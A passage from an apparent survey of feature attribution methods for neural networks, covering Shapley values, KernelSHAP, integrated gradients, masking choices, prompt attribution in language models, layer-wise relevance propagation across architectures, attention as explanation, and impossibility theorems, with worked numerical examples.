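The formula gives every subset a non-zero weight, and a black box's output on one subset cannot be inferred from its outputs on the others. An exact calculation for n features therefore needs 2ⁿ evaluations, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches of a small vision transformer's input.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes approximating the result by sampling orderings. Each ordering takes n + 1 forward passes and gives one estimate for every feature, so 196 patches and 100 orderings take 19,700 passes. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each ordering gives all the credit to whichever input comes first, so the typical error in each score is still 0.05 after 100 orderings.

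KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, keeps LIME's linear fit but changes the weights. A copy with k of the n features present gets

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features. With four features, copies with one or three present get a weight of ¼ and those with two get ⅛, so a nearly empty input counts as much as a nearly full one. When k is 0 or n the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the output exactly at both extremes. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), this means that the scores must add up to 1. The two remaining copies both have an output of 1, so the best fit is 0.5 for each input.

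Fitting to all 2ⁿ copies gives exact Shapley values, but in practice KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the copies. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it reached the same accuracy as sampling orderings with fewer evaluations, but they still used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert (2020) compared it with a statistically unbiased version and found that the original had negligible bias and much lower variance. He also developed ways to detect when the estimates have converged and to quantify their uncertainty.

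### Where Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree

For x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output is nonzero only when both inputs are present. The only nonzero coefficient is therefore c₁₂ = 1, which the Shapley values split equally, giving ½ to each input. Integrated gradients instead assign 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. At the point (α, α) on the path from the baseline, the gradient is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂, and averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives these values.

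| Method | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ · x₂² | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | n + 1 forward passes |
| RISE, p = ½ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | N forward passes |
| LIME, each removal halving the weight | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 | N forward passes |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 2ⁿ forward passes if exact |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 1/3 and 2/3 | m forward and backward passes |

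The Shapley values and the integrated gradients both add up to the output, 1, so completeness is no reason to prefer either method. They differ because Shapley values use only the function's values at the four corners, where each input is either 0 or 1, while integrated gradients depend on the values in between. At the corners, x₁ · x₂² is identical to x₁ · x₂ and to x₁ · x₂⁹, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½ for all three functions. The integrated gradients for x₁ · x₂⁹ are 0.1 and 0.9.

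Both calculations are correct. The Shapley value divides up the effect of switching features from absent to present, while integrated gradients divide up the effect of raising them all gradually together. For text, the corners (inputs where each feature is either fully absent or fully present) may be all that matters, because a word is either in a sentence or not. But a drug's dose can take any value, so looking only at the corners loses information about how the output responds to dose.

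### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

Every removal method runs the network on altered inputs, which may differ from the images it was trained on. If a grey square covers an object and the output drops, the cause may be the loss of the object or the unfamiliar square. Masks can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region revealed on a plain background, which a classifier may label "balloon" with high probability. They therefore started from a blurred copy when they tested heatmaps by gradually revealing an image. When they tested heatmaps by deleting pixels, they replaced the pixels with a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

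One reply is to fill the gaps with realistic content. In conditional sampling, v(S) is the average output over inputs that agree with the known features and look natural in the rest:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

SHAP's original definition uses this average. But Lundberg and Lee's practical algorithms assume the features are independent, and fill in the removed features without regard to the ones that remain. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches give the same result only when the features are independent.

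Suppose a network's output is x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), filling in removed features independently of those that remain gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. These scores correctly reflect that the network ignores x₂, but calculating them requires inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. Conditional sampling uses only possible inputs and gives each feature 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) develops approximations for these conditional scores. Conditional scores are useful for finding which features carry information about the output, but could mislead an auditor checking whether the network uses a protected attribute.

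Inpainting applies the same idea with a generative model that paints over the gap. For text, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests ReAGent, which fills gaps with words predicted by another language model. Filling gaps this way assumes that the model doing the filling has learned what normally belongs there, and that the user wants to give no credit to anything the surroundings imply. If an inpainting model can redraw a dog's face from its body, removing the face will hardly change the classifier's output, even if the classifier relies on the face.

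Another solution is to train the network on masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to predict hidden tokens, so its mask token comes to represent missing information. Ordinary language models, which are trained to predict the next token, have no such mask token.

How much the choice of mask matters depends on what one is measuring. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten heatmap methods by blacking out the highlighted pixels. It then repeated the comparison with blurring, noise and other replacements, and found the same trends. This supports the paper's comparison of methods, but a single heatmap could still change with the mask.

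### Removing text from a language model's prompt

With large language models, researchers usually want to know which parts of a prompt led to a response. They keep the original response fixed, remove some text from the prompt and measure how much less likely the model is to produce that response. Deleting words shifts the position of everything after them and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations therefore substitute a neutral token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the words in place but blocks every position from attending to them.

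Much of the recent work builds on *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues. ContextCite removes random subsets of sentences from the context and fits a linear formula to the log-odds of the response, log(p / (1 − p)). The fit favours formulas with few non-zero coefficients, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 forward passes were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

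Even 32 forward passes per explanation is a lot of computation for everyday use. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a predictor called AT2 that uses attention weights to estimate the effects of removal. AT2 learns one coefficient for each attention head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as using many removals to fit a new formula for each response, while a plain average of attention weights did poorly on Phi. AT2 also worked for attributing a reasoning model's final answer to its intermediate steps. Cohen-Wang et al. scored all these methods by how well they predict the effects of removal, so any flaw in removal as a measure of influence also applies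 to AT2.

A single score per word can't show that words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment score is 1 for the full sentence, −1 if either "never" or "fails" is missing, and 0 if both are. The Shapley value is then 0.5 for each word, as though each were positive on its own. If the pair also has a coefficient, the values are −1 for each word alone and +3 for the pair, which shows that the positive sentiment comes from the combination.

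The number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the length of the input, and earlier methods for finding the important ones could handle only about 20 features. SPEX handles around 1,000. It assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, which lets it decode the important combinations from the outputs. For 100 features and groups of up to five, it needs about 20,000 forward passes. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees learn such nested patterns efficiently, so their method, *ProxySPEX*, fits trees to the outputs for masked prompts and reads the combinations off the trees. It needs roughly a tenth as many forward passes as SPEX. On four datasets of text and captioned images, it predicted the effects of random masks about 15% to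 25% better than a linear formula with one score per feature.

Retrieved documents can also duplicate each other. If two passages state the same fact, the model may need only one of them, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂), so removing either one alone changes nothing. Shapley values divide the credit between them, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that they are feasible only for small numbers of documents, and acknowledges that treating documents as independent is unrealistic when they all answer the same query. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that a document the search did not retrieve gets no credit, however useful it would have been.

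A model's weights can also contain the information in a passage, and removing the passage from the prompt does not remove it from the weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from a collection used to fine-tune the model and three from a collection it had never seen. The researchers ran ContextCite and three other methods on three models, before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages the model already knew, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

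Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer can score near zero. The scores may still accurately measure the effect of removal, since a model that already stores the fact in its weights can give the same answer without the passage. A low score therefore does not prove that the passage is irrelevant, and a system that discarded low-scoring passages could remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the new facts, which may explain part of the shift in rankings.

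## Passing relevance backward through convolution, recurrence and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the weights and activations inside a network and needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas removal methods treat the network as a black box and run it many times. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to divide a classifier's score among the pixels of an image. The score is the output neuron's initial relevance. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, until all the relevance has reached the input.

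### Sharing out one neuron's relevance

Take a neuron that receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 1 and 3. The two inputs contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the output is 5. If the neuron's relevance is also 5, the inputs receive 2 and 3. In general, neuron k passes to its input i the amount

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance they pass back to it. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer and equals the network's output. Bach and colleagues compare this to a conservation law.

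The neuron in this example is h₁ from the toy network at the input (2, 1). The output there was 10 and h₂ was off, so h₁ has a relevance of 10 and the inputs receive 4 and 6, which are also their input × gradient scores. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out that the two methods always agree if the network's only nonlinearities are ReLU and max pooling and LRP uses the plain rule above. They differ once a network contains other operations or a researcher changes the rule.

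Researchers can change the rule because Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, which many formulas satisfy. One alternative is to share relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. If two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to an output of 5, the proportional rule assigns them 6 and −1. The alternative assigns them about 4.3 and 0.7, which hides that the second input lowered the output.

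The proportional rule produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they sum to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 30 and −29. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to 15 and −14.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. The γ-rule instead increases the positive weights. If both activations are positive and γ is 1, the 3 counts as 6, and the scores become about 1.9 and −0.9, which still add up to 1. Relevance is also lost through biases, which receive a share of it but have no inputs to pass it on to.

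### Feature maps that keep their place

A convolution is a weighted sum, so LRP needs no new rule for it. Each pixel receives relevance from every filter position that covered it. Many researchers use a shortcut and stop at the last feature maps, which coarsely preserve the image's layout.

The shortcut is exact for one common design, in which the network averages each final feature map over its Z positions and computes a logit F as a weighted sum of the averages. Writing Aᵏᵢⱼ for the activation of map k at position (i, j), and leaving out the bias, one can swap the order of the sums:

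F = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ ]

The bracketed term is the score for one position, and class activation mapping (CAM) displays these scores as a heatmap. The scores equal the relevances that the proportional rule would give the positions, up to the factor 1/Z.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that end differently. It replaces the weights with averaged gradients and removes negative values:

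αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

M = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

If the network ends with averaging, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, and Grad-CAM reproduces the positive part of CAM up to a constant factor. Otherwise the gradient can vary between positions, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards this variation. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 1 at both the top and the bottom of an image, and the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Then α is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives both places a score of 0.5. This is why Grad-CAM highlighted the blind strip in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

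Both methods assume that each cell of the final map represents the part of the image beneath it. In a vision transformer, researchers first have to rearrange the patch vectors into a grid, and attention may already have moved information between them. Nishankar and colleagues also had to take the gradient at the input to the last transformer block. The classifier uses only the class vector, so the final patch vectors don't affect the output and their gradient is zero.

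A variant called Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with weights built from second and third derivatives. Its formula divides by a sum of terms that can nearly cancel, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens most when every patch attends to every other. On MaxViT, a transformer that mixes information across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ produced no defined map for 78 of 100 images.

### Gates in recurrent networks

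Relevance can pass back from the last word to the first if each time step of an LSTM is treated as a separate layer. The proportional rule covers the weighted sums and the step that adds new information to the old memory. But an LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and the proportional rule compares terms in a sum. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the product is 2, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of that 2 came from the gate.

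Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all of the product's relevance to the signal. If the product has a relevance of 2, the signal gets 2 and the gate gets 0. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it helps set the size of the product and therefore how much relevance the product receives from later layers.

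Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, added a mathematical argument for giving the signal all the credit for its product with the gate. Each factor is credited with the change from the nearest point at which the product is zero. The gate comes from a sigmoid function, which never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate, being unchanged, gets no credit. The argument is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no function at all, and approximate for the tanh of a standard LSTM.

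The same rule applies to memory. If the old memory is 4, the forget gate is 0.5 and the new information is 1, the cell holds 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. A relevance of 3 then splits into 2 for the old memory and 1 for the new information. Over many steps, the relevance of an early word shrinks by the product of all the later forget gates. This reflects how the network computes, because the same gates shrank the word's contribution in the forward pass. The 2019 study also proposed LSTMs that are easier to explain, with a forget gate fixed at 1 and other gates that receive no direct input from the words.

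In film reviews, the 2017 rule produced sensible scores for negation. For the class "very negative", "n't" counted against the class when followed by "waste" and in favour of it when followed by "worth". The 2019 study compared methods by deleting words in order of relevance. Giving all the relevance to the signal was among the best methods, while splitting it equally between the factors of a product was almost no better than deleting words in random order.

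However, under this rule, a word that affects the output only by opening or closing a gate gets no relevance along that path. The 2019 study also trained tiny LSTMs to find two numbers in a list and add them. In the usual version of this task, separate markers show which numbers to add. The researchers removed the markers and placed the two numbers in a second column, because they considered it unclear how much relevance a marker should get. The rule did very well on this task, but the test left out markers, the kind of input for which ignoring gates matters most.

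### Products and softmax in transformers

Attention multiplies queries by keys before the softmax and attention weights by values after it. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalization layers as the main causes of unreliable explanations in transformers. Its remedy treats the attention weights as constants, as the LSTM rule does with gates, so the values receive all the relevance.

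*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of every product equally between its factors. One derivation of this rule uses Shapley values, which divide a product equally when the baseline is zero.

| Rule | Relevance of 0.5 | Relevance of 4 | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | 2 | LSTM gates; transformers with attention weights held constant |
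| Equal split | 1 | 1 | AttnLRP |
| Input × gradient | 2 | 2 | Any differentiable network, but the total is twice the product |

An attention output is a sum of such products. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each, and their values are 4 and 2. The output is 2 + 1 = 3. If the output's relevance is 3, the proportional rule first assigns 2 to the first product and 1 to the second. AttnLRP then splits each product's relevance equally between its attention weight and its value, so each factor gets 1 in the first product and 0.5 in the second.

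The relevance of the attention weights still has to pass back through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its linear approximation at the current input. If xᵢ is the raw score for token i, sᵢ its attention weight and Rᵢ′ the relevance of that weight, the raw score receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

In the example, the attention weights have relevances of 1 and 0.5. If both raw scores are 1, the formula gives them relevances of 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero instead of 1.5. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a hidden bias, since a softmax over N tokens still outputs 1/N when every raw score is zero. Adding the same number to every raw score also changes the relevances, even though it leaves the attention weights unchanged. If both raw scores were 3, their relevances would be 0.75 and −0.75.

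Normalization layers need separate treatment because they divide a vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector barely changes the result, so a linear approximation would assign nearly all the relevance to a bias. *XAI for Transformers* and AttnLRP treat the divisor as a constant and pass the relevance through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues also found that vision transformers, unlike language models, needed the γ-rule to suppress noise.

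The backward pass assigns relevance to every neuron it passes through, as well as to the input. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets, and the model then placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they made both changes at once, the result is only weak evidence of how much the original prediction depended on the first neuron.

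### Which product rule is better?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally at each multiplication can give scores that depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. The function is the same but the scores differ, so the rule breaks implementation invariance. The example applies to linear attention, which has no softmax, and there the two orders gave different scores on images of handwritten digits. It doesn't carry over directly to standard attention, because the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order.

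You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with the version that holds attention weights constant, using the language model BERT on film reviews. The constant version agreed better with the effect of removing one word at a time, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In early layers, AttnLRP's treatment could be better than holding the weights constant. You and colleagues also acknowledge that AttnLRP does better in tests that delete or insert many words in order of relevance.

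Part of this disagreement is about what an explanation should credit. Suppose a question leads a model to attend to a name earlier in the text and copy it. The value vector carries the name, and the query and key determine where the model attends. Holding the attention weights constant gives all the credit to the name, while the equal split also credits the words that directed attention to it. A user who wants to know where the answer came from may prefer the first method, but explaining why the model chose that name requires something like the second.

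*Revisiting LRP* argues that all such methods for transformers ignore another input, the encoding of each token's position. They therefore lose the relevance due to word order, violating conservation.

### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are computed in every forward pass, so many researchers have read them directly as relevance scores for words. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against this reading, based mostly on experiments with simple recurrent networks that had an attention layer on top. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recounts their finding that attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with gradient-based scores. Jain and Wallace also searched for and found different attention weights that emphasized other words but left the prediction almost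 unchanged. They argued that the original weights therefore did not explain the prediction.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if two tokens both have a value of 4, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 4, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Such cases are likely in recurrent networks because the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours.

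Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and that weights set by hand can take values the trained network would never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation of an output without being the only possible one. The weak correlation between attention weights and gradients is also hard to interpret, because gradients have their own failures, such as saturation.

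Researchers later looked for better ways to use attention weights. One problem is that a weight doesn't reflect the size of the value it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10 contributes 1. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for this among several proposed fixes. Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that multiplying attention weights by their gradients predicted a word's importance better than the weights alone.

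A transformer has many attention layers, and by the later ones each position holds a mixture of several tokens. Attention rollout tries to trace that mixture back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer l into one matrix Aₗ, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

In a vision transformer, the row for the class vector then gives the scores of the patches. Suppose a model has two layers and only one patch. The patch attends only to itself, and the class vector gives it an attention weight of 0.8 in each layer. Adding the identity matrix and halving the result means that the class vector keeps 0.6 of itself in each layer and takes 0.4 from the patch. After two layers it keeps 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the patch's score is 0.64.

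The formula leaves out the values and the MLP layers, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream always count equally. The resulting map is the same for every class and can't show evidence against a class. Some variants multiply the attention weights by gradients to make the map specific to a class.

By 2025, researchers had largely stopped treating raw attention weights as a complete account, but still found useful information in them. AT2, for example, uses them to predict the effects of removing text. In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied why attention maps had helped their new translation models more than most gradient maps had. They trained another transformer to reproduce each kind of map, and it reproduced the attention maps most easily. Maps that were easier to reproduce also helped the translation models more. Some of attention's advantage may therefore come from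 how easily transformers can use its maps, rather than from greater faithfulness.

### Newer designs

Rollout and AttnLRP both depend on architectural details that many recent vision models have changed. Six of the seven transformer variants that Nishankar and colleagues tested have no class vector, so they lack the attention row from which rollout takes its relevance scores. Swin also computes attention within small windows, so each layer has many small attention matrices instead of one for the whole image. AttnLRP's software had no specific rules for any of these six variants.

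Linear attention never forms the attention matrix QKᵀ. Ordinary attention has to compute it first because the softmax acts on it. Without the softmax, a network can compute KᵀV first and then multiply by Q. With 196 patches and 64-dimensional keys and values, this replaces a matrix of 38,416 entries with one of 4,096. Grad-CAM still runs on linear-attention networks, but its maps for one of them, EfficientViT, often peaked away from the object. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's final features varied only about half as much between positions as Swin's, so they contain less information about where objects are.

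State-space models have no attention layers. The best known, which *Mamba* (2023) introduced, reads a sequence step by step, and its computing cost grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Its core resembles the memory of an LSTM:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The matrices A, B and C depend on the current input, so they control what the state h keeps, adds and reveals. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from input × gradient and looked for the places where it fails to conserve relevance. They found three and wrote a rule for each:

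- **The activation function:** Mamba uses SiLU, x · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but input × gradient gives 2.18. Treating σ(x) as a constant restores 1.76.
- **The state update:** A, B and C depend on the input, which adds further terms. The rule treats them as constants, so the state and the input receive all the relevance.
- **The output gate:** Mamba multiplies y by a gate that also depends on the input, and input × gradient counts the product twice. The rule treats half of the product as a constant.

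MambaLRP handles products in two ways within one network. It uses the LSTM rule for the state update and, for the output gate, a rule that has the effect of an equal split. Both satisfy conservation, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the split for the output gate partly because it scored better in their tests. Leaving out the state-update rule worsened the results by far the most.

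They also applied the method to a Mamba model summarising texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the relevance went to the last few tokens, but some went to tokens throughout the text. When the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, earlier dates in the text received relevance.

Other researchers want to avoid writing a new method for every architecture. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, convert any network into a plain stack of layers by writing out each recurrent step as a layer and copying values that skip layers through the layers in between. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance back, one operation at a time, through the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for backpropagation. These tools reduce programming, but someone still has to decide how to divide the relevance of a product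 between the two numbers multiplied.

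## What theorems say attribution scores cannot show

People often use attribution scores to predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods are not a reliable way to answer such questions about a neural network. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule did not affect the survival results.

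### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. For completeness, the baseline can also be a distribution, in which case the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over that distribution. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients are complete and linear, and so is SHAP when it fills in removed features independently of those that remain. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional sampling, where the filled-in values depend on the remaining features, but leave the proof to later work.

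The user asks about one feature and a range around its current value: within that range, does the output rise or fall as the feature rises? The user needs some rule that turns the score into an answer. Let s₁ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all networks whose output rises, and s₂ the lowest over all those whose output falls. Then

s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. No rule that uses only the attribution score can guarantee a total above 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output changes at all.

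A single feature is enough to show why. Completeness then fixes the score as f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare three functions that small ReLU networks can compute:

| Function | Score at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) = min(2x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | −2 |
| h(x) = max(x, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 |

The functions f and g have the same score, but near 1, f rises and g falls. If a rule outputs "rises" with probability q when the score is 1, it is correct for f with probability q and for g with probability 1 − q, which add up to 1. Conversely, f and h are identical from 0.5 upward but have different scores.

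The general proof starts with a function that behaves in any way near the input and extends it with straight lines outside that range. The slopes of these lines can be chosen so that the average over the baseline gives any desired score. Linearity extends the result to many features, because a function that depends on only one of them gives that feature the same score as in the one-feature case. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if the evidence fits several answers equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of a network's internals often have this problem too.

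### Which assumptions matter

The theorem relies mainly on completeness, which ties the score to a baseline that may be far from the input. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user asks about, or there would be nothing to adjust. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough to contain functions like g and h. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly.

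The gradient has no baseline, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient gives the correct answer to the question for small enough changes. But how small the changes must be depends on the network, and the user doesn't know the limit. For g, the slope at 1 is misleading once x drops below 0.75.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that works on most networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. Suppose the output is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution score is 0.36a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which has a probability of 31%. For a family of such functions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that this probability is at least a quarter,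 though their proof only works if the baseline averages zero.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image test varied single pixels, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region, so it is weaker evidence about that use.

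### Shapley values and features that settle the output

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) makes a different criticism of Shapley values, which is that they can give a score of 0 to a feature that alone guarantees the output. One of its examples is a decision tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25.

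The scores come from averaging over the four possible inputs. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25 and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so x₁'s score is zero. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second does not change the average.

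Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Here that set is x₁ alone. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous functions with misleading scores.

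Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes the payoff to 1 if a set of features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. The tree's scores become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Checking that guarantee is hard for a complex network, so their software checks it only on a sample of inputs. They compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits and 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises.

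Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one a user needs. In the tree, x₂ affects what output someone should expect before they know x₁, and the Shapley value correctly reflects this effect. The Shapley value is misleading if the user wants to know which feature determined this output.

### Stable scores and useful advice

Many researchers want attributions to be robust, meaning that a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the scores. They also want attributions to provide recourse, meaning that a person can use them to see what to change to get a better result. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always do both.

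Suppose the output is x², and a person who can change x by up to 2 wants to raise the output by at least 1. A positive score means "increase x" and a negative score means "decrease x". Above 0.75 only an increase works, and below −0.75 only a decrease works. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either works. A continuous score that is negative below this range and positive above it must be zero somewhere within it, and at that point it doesn't indicate either direction, even though both work. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, so this happens at x = 0.

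The proof doesn't use completeness or linearity. It applies to any method that returns a single set of scores, including counterfactual explanations, which give a person an altered input that would get the desired result.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with either a lighter or a darker background, but the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME and SHAP didn't indicate a usable change either.

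One way to keep both recourse and robustness is to return every direction that works instead of a single one. Another is to use simple models in which the acceptable inputs form a convex region, with no dents or holes, so that the nearest acceptable input is unique and moves smoothly as the person's input changes. If neither is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse.

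*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a newer theorem about whether rankings of features stay stable when a model is retrained. In its example, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated, and retraining from a different random seed can reverse which of the two ranks higher. If two equally good models rank them in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same across retraining and allows no ties must be wrong about one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the Lean proof language. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models makes the ranking much more stable, but features that play the same role then tie.

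Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that users can answer their question from the scores. Caraker and colleagues also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved the two properties incompatible, but that is a misreading, since integrated gradients have both.

### Restricting the class of networks

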